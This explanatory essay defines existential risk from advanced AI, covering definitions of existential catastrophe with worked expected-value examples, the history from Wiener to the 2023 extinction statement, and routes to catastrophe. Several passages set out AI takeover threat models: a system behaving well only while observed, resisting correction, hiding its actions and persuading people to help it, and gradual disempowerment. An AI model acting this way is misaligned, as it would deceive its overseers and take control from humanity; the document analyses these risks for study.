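# Defining and assessing existential risk from advanced AI

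## The question and the terms needed to discuss it

Existential risk from advanced artificial intelligence (AI) is the chance that AI systems will end humanity, or will leave people alive but permanently unable to decide their own future. Some researchers think this chance is large enough to deserve the kind of attention governments give to nuclear war. Others think it is negligible, or that the question distracts from harms AI already causes.

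The risk is hard to judge because no AI catastrophe of this size has happened, so nobody can estimate the odds from past cases as an insurer does with house fires. People rely instead on reasoning about how AI systems work and where they are heading, experiments on existing systems, and expert opinion. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the science that more than 100 experts helped to shape, describes "loss of control" scenarios, in which AI systems operate outside anyone's control and regaining it is extremely costly or impossible. Some experts find outcomes as bad as human extinction plausible. Others argue that AI will never have the necessary abilities, or that monitoring will catch dangerous behaviour in time. Bengio and colleagues attribute this disagreement to different expectations about what future systems will be able to do, how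 they will tend to behave, and where people will use them. Evidence can bear on all three, so the question is worth investigating.

### How AI systems learn and act

Programmers write ordinary software line by line, so if a payroll program overpays someone, a programmer can find the faulty instruction and correct it. A modern AI *model* is instead a network of simple processing units joined by connections of varying strength. Engineers call these strengths weights, and training consists of adjusting them whenever the model gets an example wrong. The trained model may translate a letter or write a computer program although nobody wrote down rules for these tasks. Nobody wrote down the model's aims either, and much of the dispute about AI risk arises from this.

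A *language model* is a model that has learned to produce text by processing enormous amounts of it. A phone keyboard that suggests the next word of a message does the same job on a very small scale. Developers train large language models on billions or trillions of examples, over weeks or months, using tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips.

The next stage is *reinforcement learning*, or training by reward. Developers have the model produce answers, score them, and adjust the weights to make high-scoring answers more likely. The scores can come from people who rate the answers or from an automatic check, such as whether a proof is correct. Developers can reward only the behaviour they can observe, so the model may learn to behave well only when it is observed. Similarly, a dog rewarded for staying off the sofa may learn to stay off it only while its owner is in the room.

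An *AI agent* is a system that plans and takes actions towards a goal over many steps. It is usually a language model combined with software that gives the model tools, such as a web browser and a memory. A chatbot can explain how to claim a refund on a train ticket, whereas an agent can find the booking in the traveller's email, fill in the railway's form and check a week later whether the money has arrived. The difference matters for safety because a person can check a chatbot's answer before acting on it, but an agent's mistake may take effect before anyone sees it.

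*Superintelligence* means an AI system that far exceeds the best humans at nearly all intellectual tasks. A chess program on an ordinary phone can beat the world champion every time, and a superintelligence would have a similar lead in science, strategy, persuasion and the design of AI itself. No such system exists. To count as *artificial general intelligence*, a system need only match people at all or almost all intellectual tasks.

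*Alignment* is the tendency of a system to use its abilities in line with what people intend, and *misalignment* is the opposite. Neither term describes how capable the system is. An accountant who embezzles may be good at bookkeeping, and teaching him more of it would only make the problem worse. Bengio and colleagues add that one has to ask whose intentions are at stake, since the developer, the user and society may want different things. For example, a system that faithfully helps a fraudster is aligned with its user but misaligned with nearly everyone else.

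Two difficulties follow. The *specification problem* is the difficulty of stating what people want, or training it into a system, so that the system does what they meant when it pursues the stated goal. The *control problem* is the difficulty of keeping the ability to correct or stop a capable system. Words such as "goal" and "deception" are common in discussions of both problems. They can suggest an inner life, but they don't have to refer to one. Bengio and colleagues list the abilities that could lead to loss of control and define each by a system's observable outputs and their effects, without assuming anything about consciousness. In this usage, deception is behaviour that systematically produces false beliefs in others.

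### Risk, catastrophe and recovery

A risk is the probability of a catastrophe, and the catastrophe is the event itself. Writers confuse the two often enough that a post for the research group Convergence Analysis collects examples. One comes from a paper on engineered pandemics, which gives each pandemic a one in ten thousand chance of "causing an existential risk". If "risk" here means "catastrophe", one such pandemic in ten thousand would wipe out humanity. Read literally, the phrase means that only one in ten thousand would carry any danger of doing so, which cannot be right, because every global pandemic carries at least a small danger.

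The probability of something that has never happened can be understood as a measure of the evidence someone has. The philosopher Nick Bostrom, who introduced the term "existential risk" in its current sense, illustrates this with the first atomic bomb test. Some people at the time worried that the explosion might ignite the atmosphere. Physicists now know that it could not have, but *Existential Risks* (Bostrom, 2002) still counts the test as an existential risk, because the people who had to decide could not rule out the disaster on what they knew then. A probability in this sense can later fall to zero without showing that the worry was foolish, and two well-informed people can give different probabilities without either having miscalculated.

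Bostrom sorts risks by how many people they touch (scope) and how badly (intensity), with these examples:

| Scope | Endurable | Terminal |
|---|---|---|
| Personal | Theft of a car | Fatal car crash |
| Local | Recession in one country | Genocide |
| Global | Thinning of the ozone layer | Existential risk |

The two columns differ in whether humanity could recover. Bostrom classes a world war fought with conventional weapons as endurable, along with a Nazi-style empire that lasts a decade, because humanity as a whole could eventually recover from either, even though many individuals would not. He adds that calling these disasters "endurable" does not mean they are acceptable.

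Grey and Segerie (2025), in *The AI Risk Spectrum*, apply the same test to AI. They call a risk catastrophic when it affects about a tenth of the world's population but leaves room for eventual recovery, citing the Black Death and the 1918 influenza as historical cases. Cyberattacks that cripple a country's financial system would move toward that threshold, as would AI surveillance that keeps hundreds of millions of people under authoritarian control. The risk becomes existential if the damage is permanent, for instance if no one could ever remove the regime that runs the surveillance. The same use of a technology can therefore be catastrophic or existential, depending on whether people can undo the result. Extinction is the clearest example of an existential catastrophe, but not the only one. Definitions differ on how much of the future must be lost before the term applies.

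### From Wiener to the 2023 statement

People worried about machines taking over long before computers existed. *AI Risk & Opportunity* (lukeprog, 2012), a post on the forum LessWrong, gives a timeline that begins in 1863 with the English writer Samuel Butler, who expected machines to become the dominant power on Earth and proposed destroying them all. In 1951, the computing pioneer Alan Turing also thought people should expect machines to take control at some stage.

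In *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation*, Norbert Wiener (1960), a mathematician at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, described how such harm could come about. He started from checkers programs that could beat the person who had written them after 10 to 20 hours of learning, which made it hard to maintain that a machine can produce only what somebody put into it. Wiener then compared machines to the magic in fairy tales, which grants wishes literally. If a bottle factory is programmed for maximum production, its owner may go bankrupt on unsaleable bottles before finding out that he should have stopped six months earlier. A military machine trained on a war game with badly chosen rules for victory may win on points at the cost of the nation's survival.

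Wiener's argument also depended on speed. A machine that works much faster than its operators may do its damage before they have the information they need to step in. He therefore warned that if people cannot interfere with a machine once it is running, they had better be sure that its purpose is the one they really want and "not merely a colorful imitation of it". The condition matters because a wrong purpose does limited damage in a machine that people can stop. The factory owner, for example, has only a bad year because someone eventually turns off the line. The specification problem endangers humanity only where the control problem is also unsolved, so any serious case for existential risk from misaligned AI has to establish both.

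In *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965), the British statistician I. J. Good defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses any person, however clever, in all intellectual activities. Because designing machines is an intellectual activity, Good argued, such a machine could design better machines, which could design better ones still, and this "intelligence explosion" would leave human intelligence far behind. Good called the machine the last invention people need ever make, provided it is docile enough to tell them how to keep it under control. The technology site Gizmodo observes that discussions of AI rarely leave this passage out. However, they often omit the proviso about control. For example, organism.earth's page of quotations, *All quotes from Irving John Good's*, ends the passage just before it.

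The reasoning shows that each improvement could lead to further improvement, but not how fast, because each round might be harder than the one before. Good was not simply a pessimist, since the paper opens with the claim that human survival depends on building such a machine early. But by 1970, in a passage that lukeprog reproduces, Good had also dismissed the obvious safeguard of cutting the power, arguing that the machine could recommend its own operators, recommend that they be well paid, and later replace them with robots.

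Bostrom's 2002 paper placed these ideas in a general catalogue of ways humanity might end. Its entry on AI describes a superintelligence that is asked to solve a mathematical problem, turns all the matter in the solar system into a calculating device, and kills the person who asked. Bostrom ranked this "badly programmed superintelligence" fourth among the sudden routes to extinction, below nuclear war and the possibility that we live in a computer simulation and somebody switches it off. He offered the ordering mainly as a starting point for discussion. AI later rose in the rankings. Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence* was devoted to the subject and became a New York Times bestseller, according to the encyclopedia entry *Nick Bostrom*.

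On 30 May 2023 the Center for AI Safety, an American non-profit, published its one-sentence *Statement on AI Risk*, which says that reducing "the risk of extinction from AI" should be a global priority, alongside pandemics and nuclear war. The statement was newsworthy because of who signed it. Center for AI Safety's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023) lists three winners of the Turing Award, computing's highest honour: Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and Martin Hellman. Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig, who wrote the standard AI textbook, also signed. Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Dario Amodei of Anthropic, the heads of three companies building the most advanced systems, signed too, but Meta's leaders did not.

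The organisers wanted to make it common knowledge that many experts take the danger seriously. The list of signatories is good evidence of this, but poor evidence of how great the danger is. Signatories chose themselves, so the list can't be used to work out what share of experts agree with them, and the sentence they signed gives no probability of extinction and no account of how it would happen. The sentence also covers only extinction, which leaves out futures in which people survive but have no say in what happens to them.

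### What AI systems can do in late 2026

AI has advanced well beyond the chatbots of 2023, and even descriptions from the end of 2025 are out of date. At that time, Bengio and colleagues listed things that most experts agreed AI could not do, including carrying out projects of several days alone and solving mathematical problems that demand new insight. They also reported that agents could reliably complete some programming tasks that take a person about half an hour, up from under 10 minutes a year earlier, and that the length of time agents could work alone had doubled about every seven months since 2019. In July 2025, models from Google DeepMind and OpenAI solved five of the six problems at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for the world's best school-age mathematicians, earning a gold-medal score. Agents now work alone or in large teams, and AI writes most of the code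 at the leading AI companies, which makes Good's 1965 argument seem much less remote.

### The steps of an assessment

The question "Could AI end humanity?" is too large to answer at once. It breaks into smaller questions, and their order matters because the answer to a later one often depends on assumptions made earlier.

1. Choose a definition of existential catastrophe. Two people who give the same probability may have different events in mind.
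2. Name the outcomes that would count, and the routes by which AI could bring each of them about.
3. Set out the argument as premises, and work out how doubts about each premise combine.
4. Judge whether AI systems will have goals their makers did not intend.
5. Judge whether systems with such goals would seek power or resist correction.
6. Judge whether they could overpower people, and whether people could stop them.
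7. Read the surveys, forecasts and personal estimates, with an eye to what exactly each respondent was answering.
8. Weigh the objections to raising existential risk at all, including the complaint that it crowds out present harms.
9. Look at what stories about robots have led people to expect of AI.
10. Ask how those expectations affect which AI problems get attention, specification and control above all.
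11. Decide what the evidence supports, and what further evidence would settle the rest.

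## Choosing a definition of existential catastrophe

People who agree that human extinction would be an existential catastrophe disagree about what else counts as one. This disagreement matters more for AI than for most other dangers because AI might leave people alive but powerless, or replace them with beings whose lives could be worth living, whereas an asteroid that wiped out humanity would leave no successors.

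### From extinction to expected value

The simplest definition covers only extinction. Cotton-Barratt and Ord (2015), in *Existential Risk and Existential Hope*, show what it leaves out with a story about a totalitarian regime. The regime takes over the world, prevents any rebellion through mass surveillance and lasts for thousands of years, until a supervolcano makes farming impossible and everyone dies. Under this definition, the eruption is the catastrophe, even though the regime had done most of the damage long before.

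Bostrom (2002) avoids this problem by defining an existential risk as one where a bad outcome would "annihilate Earth-originating intelligent life or permanently and drastically curtail its potential". Because the definition includes curtailed potential, the regime counts as an existential catastrophe, which occurs when the regime takes over.

In 2013 Bostrom changed the wording to "premature extinction" of such life, or "the permanent and drastic destruction of its potential for desirable future development". The definition specifies "premature" because extinction is a catastrophe only if it comes early. Greaves (2023), in *Concepts of existential catastrophe*, a survey of the possible definitions, points out that humanity will die out at some point anyway, if only because the universe will run down. The word "desirable" makes clear that growth alone isn't enough, since a civilisation could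 spread across the galaxy and contain nothing of value.

The word "permanent" is still a problem. Suppose the totalitarian regime leaves a slight chance of escape, and humanity eventually escapes. The loss wasn't permanent, so it seems that no existential catastrophe took place, even though people had nearly as much reason to prevent this regime as an inescapable one. Cotton-Barratt and Ord therefore define an existential catastrophe as an event that destroys a large part of expected value. Expected value is the value of each possible result multiplied by its probability, added up over all the results. For example, a raffle ticket with a one in ten chance of winning £50 has an expected value of £5.

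On this definition, the regime is an existential catastrophe as soon as it takes power, whatever happens later. Losing the last hope of escape would be another existential catastrophe, because most of the remaining expected value would go with it. Cotton-Barratt and Ord call an escape an "existential eucatastrophe", borrowing J. R. R. Tolkien's word for the sudden happy turn in a fairy tale.

Ord's 2020 book *The Precipice* returned to potential, defining an existential catastrophe more briefly as "the destruction of humanity's longterm potential". The definition doesn't need to mention extinction separately, since an extinct humanity has no potential. Convergence Analysis quotes Ord's explanation that the destruction may be nearly complete, with "some remote chance of recovery" left, so a slim hope of escape no longer disqualifies the regime. The event also doesn't have to look like a disaster.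 Ord would count humanity settling forever for its present condition, and compares this to parents deciding not to educate their child. Nobody suffers at the time, but the child may have lost most of what life could have offered.

Ord's wording has become common in work on AI. Carlsmith's *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2021) and *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) both use it.

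### Outcomes, prospects and probabilities

These definitions leave open whether to judge an event by what actually follows from it (*ex post*) or by the prospects it leaves at the time (*ex ante*). Greaves shows that the ex post approach has an odd consequence. If somebody helps a stranger across the road, the small delay might change which children are born later. If a descendant of one of those children becomes permanent dictator of the world, helping the stranger counts as an existential catastrophe. Greaves finds this strange but perhaps harmless, since nobody could have foreseen it and refusing to help might have turned out equally badly. A more practical difficulty is that after a real takeover, nobody could be sure it was an existential catastrophe ex post without knowing that it would last, whereas people could call it one ex ante straight away.

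"Potential" is also ambiguous. Greaves concludes that the only satisfactory reading is expected value, and that it would be less confusing to use that term instead. One alternative reading is the value of the best future that is still possible. On that reading, a dictatorship with a 1% chance of being overthrown would not reduce humanity's potential, because the best future would still be possible. Even extinction might not reduce it, since Greaves notes that a quantum fluctuation could in principle restore humanity. Another reading is how well things would go if humanity acted as wisely as it could. This excludes the cases that worry people, such as a permanent dictatorship, which is a catastrophe because humanity won't act wisely.

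Expected value requires probabilities. If these were simply one person's degrees of belief, a bad day that made that person more pessimistic about the future would count as an existential catastrophe. Cotton-Barratt and Ord have in mind objective probabilities, like the one-half chance that a fair coin lands heads. Political events may have objective probabilities too. President Kennedy put the chance of all-out nuclear war during the Cuban Missile Crisis at "somewhere between one out of three and even". But it is unclear how much detail about the world to include when assigning such probabilities, because with enough physical detail the outcome may already be settled.

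Greaves prefers *evidential* probabilities, the degrees of belief that the available evidence supports, but these also raise a problem. A dictatorship's inner circle might secretly know that its AI technology makes the regime impossible to overthrow. If the public found out, the expected value of the future would fall sharply on the public's evidence, even though the catastrophe was the takeover and the discovery only revealed it. Greaves therefore counts only the changes an event would cause and ignores what it would reveal, an operation called *counterfactual imaging*.

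The resulting test is a short inequality. An event is an existential catastrophe if

E(before) − E(after) > α × [E(before) − E(extinction)]

where E is the expected value of the future and α is the fraction that has to be lost. The term E(extinction) is the value if humanity died out at once, without pain. Greaves also requires the loss to be permanent. This sets aside far-fetched cases such as a sadist who creates an astronomical number of tortured people, after whose deaths everything returns to normal.

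### A worked example

Suppose that the future has a 60% chance of being worth 100 and a 40% chance of being worth 0, and that extinction is also worth 0. The expected value of the future is 0.6 × 100 + 0.4 × 0 = 60.

Civilisation then collapses, with a 50% chance of full recovery. The expected value returns to 60 if it recovers, and the future is worth 0 if it doesn't. The expected value is now 0.5 × 60 = 30, half of what it was. But the best future people can still reach is worth 100, as before.

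Now suppose an AI takeover happens instead of a collapse, and the best future still reachable is worth 5. People might, for example, live comfortably but have no say in anything that matters. The expected value can't be higher than 5, so the takeover has removed at least 55 of the original 60, or about 92%.

| Definition | Collapse with a 50% chance of recovery | AI takeover that caps the future at 5 |
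|---|---|---|
| Extinction only | No | No, if people survive |
| Bostrom (2002 and 2013), with potential read as the best reachable future | No, it is still 100 | Yes, it falls from 100 to 5 |
| Ord (2020) | No, 50% is not a remote chance | Yes |
| Expected value, more than 50% lost | Borderline, exactly half is lost | Yes |
| Expected value, more than 90% lost | No | Yes |
| Actual value (*ex post*) | Only if recovery fails and the future would have gone well | Only if the future would have gone well |

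The collapse is exactly at the 50% threshold, and would cross it if the chance of recovery were 49%. Judged by what actually follows, the collapse has a 30% chance of being an existential catastrophe, which is the 50% chance that civilisation doesn't recover multiplied by the 60% chance that it had a good future to lose.

The dictatorship with a 1% chance of overthrow shows why the choice between potential and expected value matters. In the same units, it lowers the expected value from 60 to 0.6, a loss of 99%, but leaves the value of the best reachable future at 100. A definition based only on the best reachable future would therefore not count the dictatorship as an existential catastrophe.

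### How much must be lost, and of what

Greaves suggests setting α at 90% but thinks 50% would also be reasonable, because the concept is vague. Ord leaves the threshold open but says that "the greater part of our potential is gone and very little remains". Convergence Analysis would write "the vast majority" into the definition to make this explicit.

Whatever threshold a definition sets, some permanent losses will fall below it, and they may still matter more than an existential risk. *Beyond Existential Risk* (2026) gives an example in which terrorists with advanced bioweapons create a 1% risk of extinction this century. A strong world government would eliminate the risk, but its authoritarian control would make civilisation 5% worse at all future times. If the future is otherwise worth 100, the expected value is 99 without the world government and 95 with it. A person who cared only about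 minimising existential risk would still choose the world government.

The paper argues that existential risk is a sufficient guide only if nearly all possible futures are either very good or close to worthless. In a discussion of *Against Maxipok*, a shorter version of the argument, one commenter replies that this is roughly true. The commenter suggests that most arrangements that could lock civilisation out of the best futures would leave it with less than a tenth of the value it could otherwise have had, and would therefore count as existential catastrophes. If so, the exact threshold would seldom matter. But the commenter offers this as an intuition, and it's easy to think of exceptions, such as a galaxy divided between two groups with only one half put to good use.

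People also disagree about what humanity has the potential for. Torres (2015), in *Problems with Defining an Existential Risk*, contrasts transhumanists, who want to use technology to move beyond human biology, with anarcho-primitivists, who think humanity should return to hunting and gathering. No fact could settle which group is right about humanity's potential. Cremer and Kemp (2024), in *Democratising Risk*, object that Bostrom's account builds in the transhumanist answer, because it treats failure to reach technological maturity as an existential catastrophe. On that account, a billion years of fair and sustainable life without major technical progress would belong in the same category as death by nuclear war.

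Ord hopes to postpone the question of what humanity's potential is. He thinks humanity should first make itself safe, and then take time to answer the question in a "Long Reflection". Cremer and Kemp reply that people can't know whether their potential is safe until they have decided what it is. They recommend studying the causes of extinction and global catastrophe separately from the question of which futures are good.

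Cremer and Kemp's objection is strong when the supposed catastrophe is a peaceful plateau. It is weaker when the catastrophe is a permanent tyranny enforced by AI, which people with very different values would want to avoid. Cremer and Kemp themselves suggest beginning with dystopias that hardly anyone would choose. As Greaves notes, extinction is the only existing definition that avoids value judgements altogether, but it excludes such a tyranny.

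### Whether AI successors count as humanity

Bostrom's phrase "Earth-originating intelligent life" is deliberately wider than *Homo sapiens*. Greaves argues that if our descendants evolved into a different species, that would be no cause for concern in itself. From an impartial point of view, replacement by AI need not be a catastrophe either, provided the AI has the intelligence and the capacity for good and bad experiences that make humans matter. Even replacement by an AI without feelings might not be a catastrophe if the AI created large numbers of other beings with good lives.

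Ord holds a similar view for a different reason. In a passage that another Convergence Analysis post quotes, Ord writes that humans are the only beings we know of who respond to moral reasons, and that "humanity" should include any new moral agents they create. But Ord's examples of existential catastrophe include a world in which people deliberately replace themselves with machines that cannot feel, without realising how much less valuable the machines are. Unrelated beings don't count as successors on any of these views. If they did, human extinction would not be a catastrophe as long as aliens were doing well elsewhere.

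Torres shows that the wide definition can fail to count human extinction as an existential catastrophe. In Torres's example, somebody copies the mind of a religious extremist into a computer. The copy multiplies, and its descendants become superintelligent, kill every human being, and go on to settle the cosmos and live happily. Read literally, Bostrom's definition doesn't count this as an existential catastrophe, because intelligent life from Earth has survived and prospered, although Torres adds that Bostrom does regard such an outcome as one. The narrow definition can count too much as a catastrophe. If only the survival of *Homo sapiens* counts, then slow evolution into a wiser and kinder species would be a catastrophe.

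Torres tentatively proposes defining the victims as the present population or any future population that we care about. This gives the expected answer in both stories, but the dispute then becomes about who "we" are. Someone who would welcome the uploaded minds as heirs could accept the new definition and still deny that anything terrible had happened.

Carlsmith handles the problem better by making the claim that permanent disempowerment would be an existential catastrophe a separate premise, with its own probability. Carlsmith is concerned with disempowerment that AI systems impose after people have lost control of them, and doesn't assume that humans should always keep power. Separating the premise shows whether people disagree about what will happen or about how bad it would be. Suppose two people both think there is a 10% chance that AI will replace humanity. One considers any such replacement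 a catastrophe and reports an existential risk of 10%. The other thinks there is an even chance that the successors' lives would be as valuable as ours, and reports 5%.

### Whether extinction would be a catastrophe

Greaves measures other losses against extinction, which makes sense only if extinction would be enormously bad. Some philosophers doubt that it would be. On a *person-affecting* view, roughly, an event is bad only if it is bad for somebody. People who are never born don't exist to be worse off, so the absence of future generations harms no one. *Total utilitarians* instead add up the well-being of everyone who will ever live, so on their view the loss could be immense.

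Others think the future may contain more suffering than happiness, or that preventing suffering is much more important than creating happiness. *Beyond Existential Risk* describes an extreme version of this view, in which there is a limit to how good the future can be but none to how bad. Even a minuscule chance of torment across the roughly 10²² star systems within reach could then make human survival worse in expectation than extinction. The paper presents this as a problem for the idea of such a limit, and doesn't recommend extinction. Other critics point to the harm that humans do to other animals. Bostrom conceded in 2002 that defining sudden extinction as a disaster assumes that being alive is no worse than not existing, which Schopenhauer denied.

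The person-affecting objection does little to excuse an AI system that kills everyone, because the victims would be more than eight billion people who already exist. Cremer and Kemp cite the philosopher Elizabeth Finneron-Burns, who holds that extinction would be wrong because of the suffering and trauma it could cause, not because billions of future people would never be born. On such a view, killing everyone is only slightly worse than killing 99% of people. For a total utilitarian it is vastly worse, since the surviving 1% might rebuild. The dispute therefore matters a great deal to someone dividing money between preventing extinction and preventing smaller disasters, though both are serious concerns on either view.

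People who fear future suffering have their own reason to worry about AI, since a permanent regime that nobody can correct could cause such suffering. Greaves observes that people who don't think extinction is very bad will probably still want a term for outcomes like permanent totalitarian rule. They would need a different standard for deciding which outcomes it covers.

None of these arguments makes extinction less likely. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) separates probability from severity by defining expected loss as the probability of an event multiplied by the average loss if it happens. The ethical dispute is about the size of the loss, so a person who thinks extinction would be no great tragedy can accept someone else's estimate of its probability.

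### Matching the definition to the question

Extinction is the best choice for a forecast or a survey question, since people with opposite values can agree on whether it has happened. Cotton-Barratt and Ord recommend saying "extinction risk" whenever that is what one means. Loss of potential suits discussions of AI takeover because it covers outcomes in which people survive but lose power. Expected value is most useful for decisions that involve partial losses, such as whether to accept the world government, although it requires estimates of the future's value, which nobody can measure. Judging by actual results suits historians, but historians living under a dictatorship could not be sure that it was permanent.

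A workable compromise for most questions about AI is to define an existential catastrophe as an event that causes human extinction or permanently destroys most of the value humanity's future could have had. Anyone who uses this definition should also say whether AI successors count.

Switching definitions partway through an argument leads to mistakes. Ord estimated a one in six chance of existential catastrophe over the next hundred years, and Cremer and Kemp complain that the media repeatedly report this as the chance of extinction, which is a narrower event. The reverse mistake is to conclude that AI poses no existential risk because it could never find and kill every person. This ignores outcomes in which people survive but never regain control.

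The definition can also change a risk estimate when everyone has the same disaster in mind. Suppose there is a 10% chance of a collapse from which civilisation has a 40% chance of recovering. The collapse destroys 60% of the expected value, so the existential risk is 10% if the definition counts any event that destroys at least half of that value. It is 6% if the definition counts only permanent collapses. Comparing estimates that use different definitions could therefore suggest that the risk had fallen when only the definition had changed.

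## Naming the outcomes and the routes by which AI could bring them about

AI could cause an existential catastrophe in several ways, some of which don't involve a hostile machine. A claim that AI poses an existential risk is hard to test unless it includes both a specific outcome and a route to it.

### Four end states

*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (Mikołaj and Krzysztof Sienicki, October 2026) distinguishes three end states. *Extinction* means that no member of *Homo sapiens* is alive. *Irreversible collapse* means that people survive but have permanently lost the capacity to rebuild a viable civilisation, even one unlike today's. *Permanent disempowerment* means that people, though possibly still numerous, healthy and rich, have lost meaningful influence over civilisation's direction and every realistic way of regaining it.

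*Reframing AI Loss of Control* (2026) reports three forms of disempowerment that the researcher Bales described in 2024. AI systems might actively exercise power over people (domination), undermine people's ability to get what they want (incapacitation), or play the main part in deciding humanity's future (disenfranchisement). Disenfranchisement could happen without the other two. For example, people might get everything they ask for in daily life while AI systems decide what happens to the rest of the solar system.

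Lasting rule by a few people using AI is best treated as a fourth end state. Grey and Segerie list a totalitarian regime that nobody can remove separately from disempowerment by AI systems. The Sienickis' account of human influence doesn't specify how that influence is divided among people, so it doesn't settle whether humanity is still in charge under a dictator. The distinction also matters for prevention, because AI that obeys its owner perfectly won't seize power for itself but would be very useful to an owner who wants to seize it.

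*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025) points out that even totalitarian states have so far needed people to staff their security forces. Those people can refuse an order or join a coup. A regime whose police, soldiers and officials were obedient machines would no longer face that danger.

### Why evidence for one is not evidence for another

If a test showed that AI agents could shut down a country's banks, that would be evidence that AI could cause severe disruption, but the country might recover within a month. Even a collapse that lasts for centuries may be recoverable, so anyone who claims that a collapse would be irreversible has to explain why the survivors could never rebuild. Grey and Segerie, citing earlier research, describe a collapse without recovery as possible but extremely improbable.

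The same gap exists between delegation and disempowerment. A company that hands its payroll to a contractor has given up some control, but it can cancel the contract. Evidence that people leave more decisions to AI would show disempowerment only if there were also evidence that they can't regain control of those decisions.

The end states can also overlap or follow one another. If AI systems took control and later killed everyone, the same future would contain both disempowerment and extinction. Adding separate estimates for the two would count that future twice.

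### Whether AI could kill everyone

Extinction needs its own argument because killing most people is much easier than killing all of them. *Extinction of the human species* (2025), a review of possible causes, notes that only some global catastrophes would end the species. One that did would have to reach virtually everyone, in every environment where people live, and leave any survivors unable to support themselves or reproduce. People would also have to fail to learn about the threat and respond in time.

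In 2025 RAND, an American research organisation, studied whether AI could cause human extinction. Michael Vermeer, who led the study, describes it in the Scientific American article *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?*. The team of three started from the hypothesis that nobody can describe a scenario in which AI is conclusively an extinction threat, because people are too adaptable, numerous and widely dispersed. They then looked for counterexamples involving nuclear war, disease and climate change. They asked only whether an AI system could kill everyone, not whether it would try.

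Vermeer and colleagues concluded that extinction would be very hard to bring about, but that they couldn't rule it out. They thought nuclear war would probably leave survivors. Disease and deliberate, extreme changes to the climate were more plausible threats, though each would be immensely difficult to carry out. Vermeer calculated that a disease that killed 99.99% of people would still leave more than 800,000 alive, and a few thousand might be enough to revive the species.

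According to the RAND team, an AI system would need all four of the following to succeed:

- the objective of causing extinction
- control of the physical systems that create the threat
- the ability to persuade people to help it and to hide what it was doing
- the ability to keep operating after the people who supported it were gone

*Yes RAND, AI could really cause human extinction*, a reply from the Existential Risk Observatory, argues that conquerors seldom need to kill everybody to take control. In 1940 the Netherlands surrendered after the bombing of Rotterdam killed 1,150 people, about 0.01% of the country's nine million. The reply argues that an AI system that gained control in a similar way could cause extinction later, by any means and over any length of time. It also questions whether a system far cleverer than RAND's researchers would limit itself to the three kinds of threat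 they examined.

The Dutch example is good evidence that taking control requires much less killing than extinction does. It doesn't show that extinction would follow, because a system that was already secure might have no reason to kill anyone. The complaint about the three threats is harder to answer. RAND could learn from three threats whether extinction is possible, but not how difficult it would be by means nobody has considered.

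RAND also assumed that the AI system would be trying to cause extinction. Critch and Tsimerman (2025), in *A Taxonomy of Omnicidal Futures Involving Artificial Intelligence*, allow for deaths that nobody intended. They define *omnicide* as an event that kills all or almost all humans, and classify each case by who, if anyone, intended to kill:

1. Nobody did. For example, an economy run by machines might stop growing food because other uses of the land were more profitable.
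2. States did, as in a war between automated armies.
3. Institutions did, such as companies fighting governments.
4. Individuals or small groups did, because they wanted humanity to end.
5. An AI system did.

A case that fits several categories goes into the earliest one. An intention to kill some people is enough, so a war that killed nearly everyone would count as intentional even if both sides had expected most people to survive. Critch and Tsimerman leave out extinction through falling birth rates because it kills nobody.

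The scheme covers every omnicide by construction, so its completeness is not evidence of how likely any of them is. The first category also combines problems with different remedies. It would include both a misaligned system that ruined the world's farmland as a side effect, which better training might have prevented, and an economy that caused omnicide even though every machine did what its owner asked. Because killing "almost all" humans is enough for omnicide, some omnicides would leave enough survivors to rebuild and would not be extinctions in RAND's sense.

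### Sudden and cumulative routes

Grey and Segerie sort the routes by cause, which works for all four end states. One cause is misalignment. Another is *misuse*, in which somebody uses a system to do harm, though the system may work exactly as designed. *Systemic* risks arise when many people and AI systems interact and produce a result that none of them chose. Real cases may combine these causes. A government might rush an untested system into service to tighten its grip on power, then lose control of the system.

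In *Two Types of AI Existential Risk*, Kasirzadeh (2024) argues that most discussion has focused on *decisive* risk, in which abrupt, large-scale events cause extinction or irreversible decline. Kasirzadeh contrasts this with *accumulative* risk, in which smaller disruptions gradually weaken society until a further shock causes an irreversible collapse. Climate change is similar in that each emission of greenhouse gas does little harm, but the total may do a great deal.

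The decisive route begins with a single superintelligence that has access to nearly every part of society. Each resource it acquires makes it better at acquiring more, and nothing counteracts this growth. The accumulative route begins with many different AI systems, each of which disrupts only some parts of society. These disruptions reinforce one another, and each leaves society less able to repair the next.

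Kasirzadeh illustrates the accumulative route with a scenario set in 2040 called "perfect storm MISTER", which stands for manipulation, insecurity, surveillance and erosion of trust, economic destabilisation, and rights infringement. People no longer know which news to believe, automation has eliminated nearly 40% of the jobs that existed before 2025, and governments watch everyone. Then a cyberattack that a healthier society might have survived causes blackouts on three continents. Markets crash, riots break out, and distrust prevents governments from organising a joint response. Regional conflicts grow into larger wars.

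Earlier civilisations have collapsed without ending humanity or its ability to rebuild. Kasirzadeh replies that none of them was as interconnected as the modern world, and cites how quickly COVID-19 disrupted economies everywhere. Interconnection explains how a collapse could become global, but not why it would be permanent, and the fact that economies recovered from the pandemic weakens the example. The argument therefore supports the risk of a global catastrophe better than that of an existential one.

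Another objection is that nobody could track so many interacting disruptions. Kasirzadeh takes this as a reason to monitor them, as financial regulators monitor threats to the whole banking system. Decisive risk calls for something closer to the control of nuclear weapons, with emergency plans and international inspection of the most advanced AI projects.

### Gradual disempowerment, step by step

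Kulveit and colleagues describe a cumulative route that needs no collapse. The economy could be booming while people lose control of it. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* classifies this kind of loss of control as unintentional and as the work of many agents. The argument has six steps:

1. Economies, governments and cultures broadly give people what they want, but nothing guarantees that they will continue to.
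2. People keep these systems on course in two ways. They make deliberate choices, for example by voting or by boycotting a company. They also do the work, so the systems can't function without them.
3. If AI does the work instead, both kinds of influence weaken. A strike has little force when the employer doesn't need the strikers.
4. Where these systems already reward harmful behaviour, AI may pursue the rewards more effectively than people did.
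5. Trouble spreads from one system to another. Companies that profit from replacing workers can spend the profits on lobbying and advertising, which makes further replacement easier.
6. People eventually can't command resources or influence outcomes. In the worst case they can't even feed themselves.

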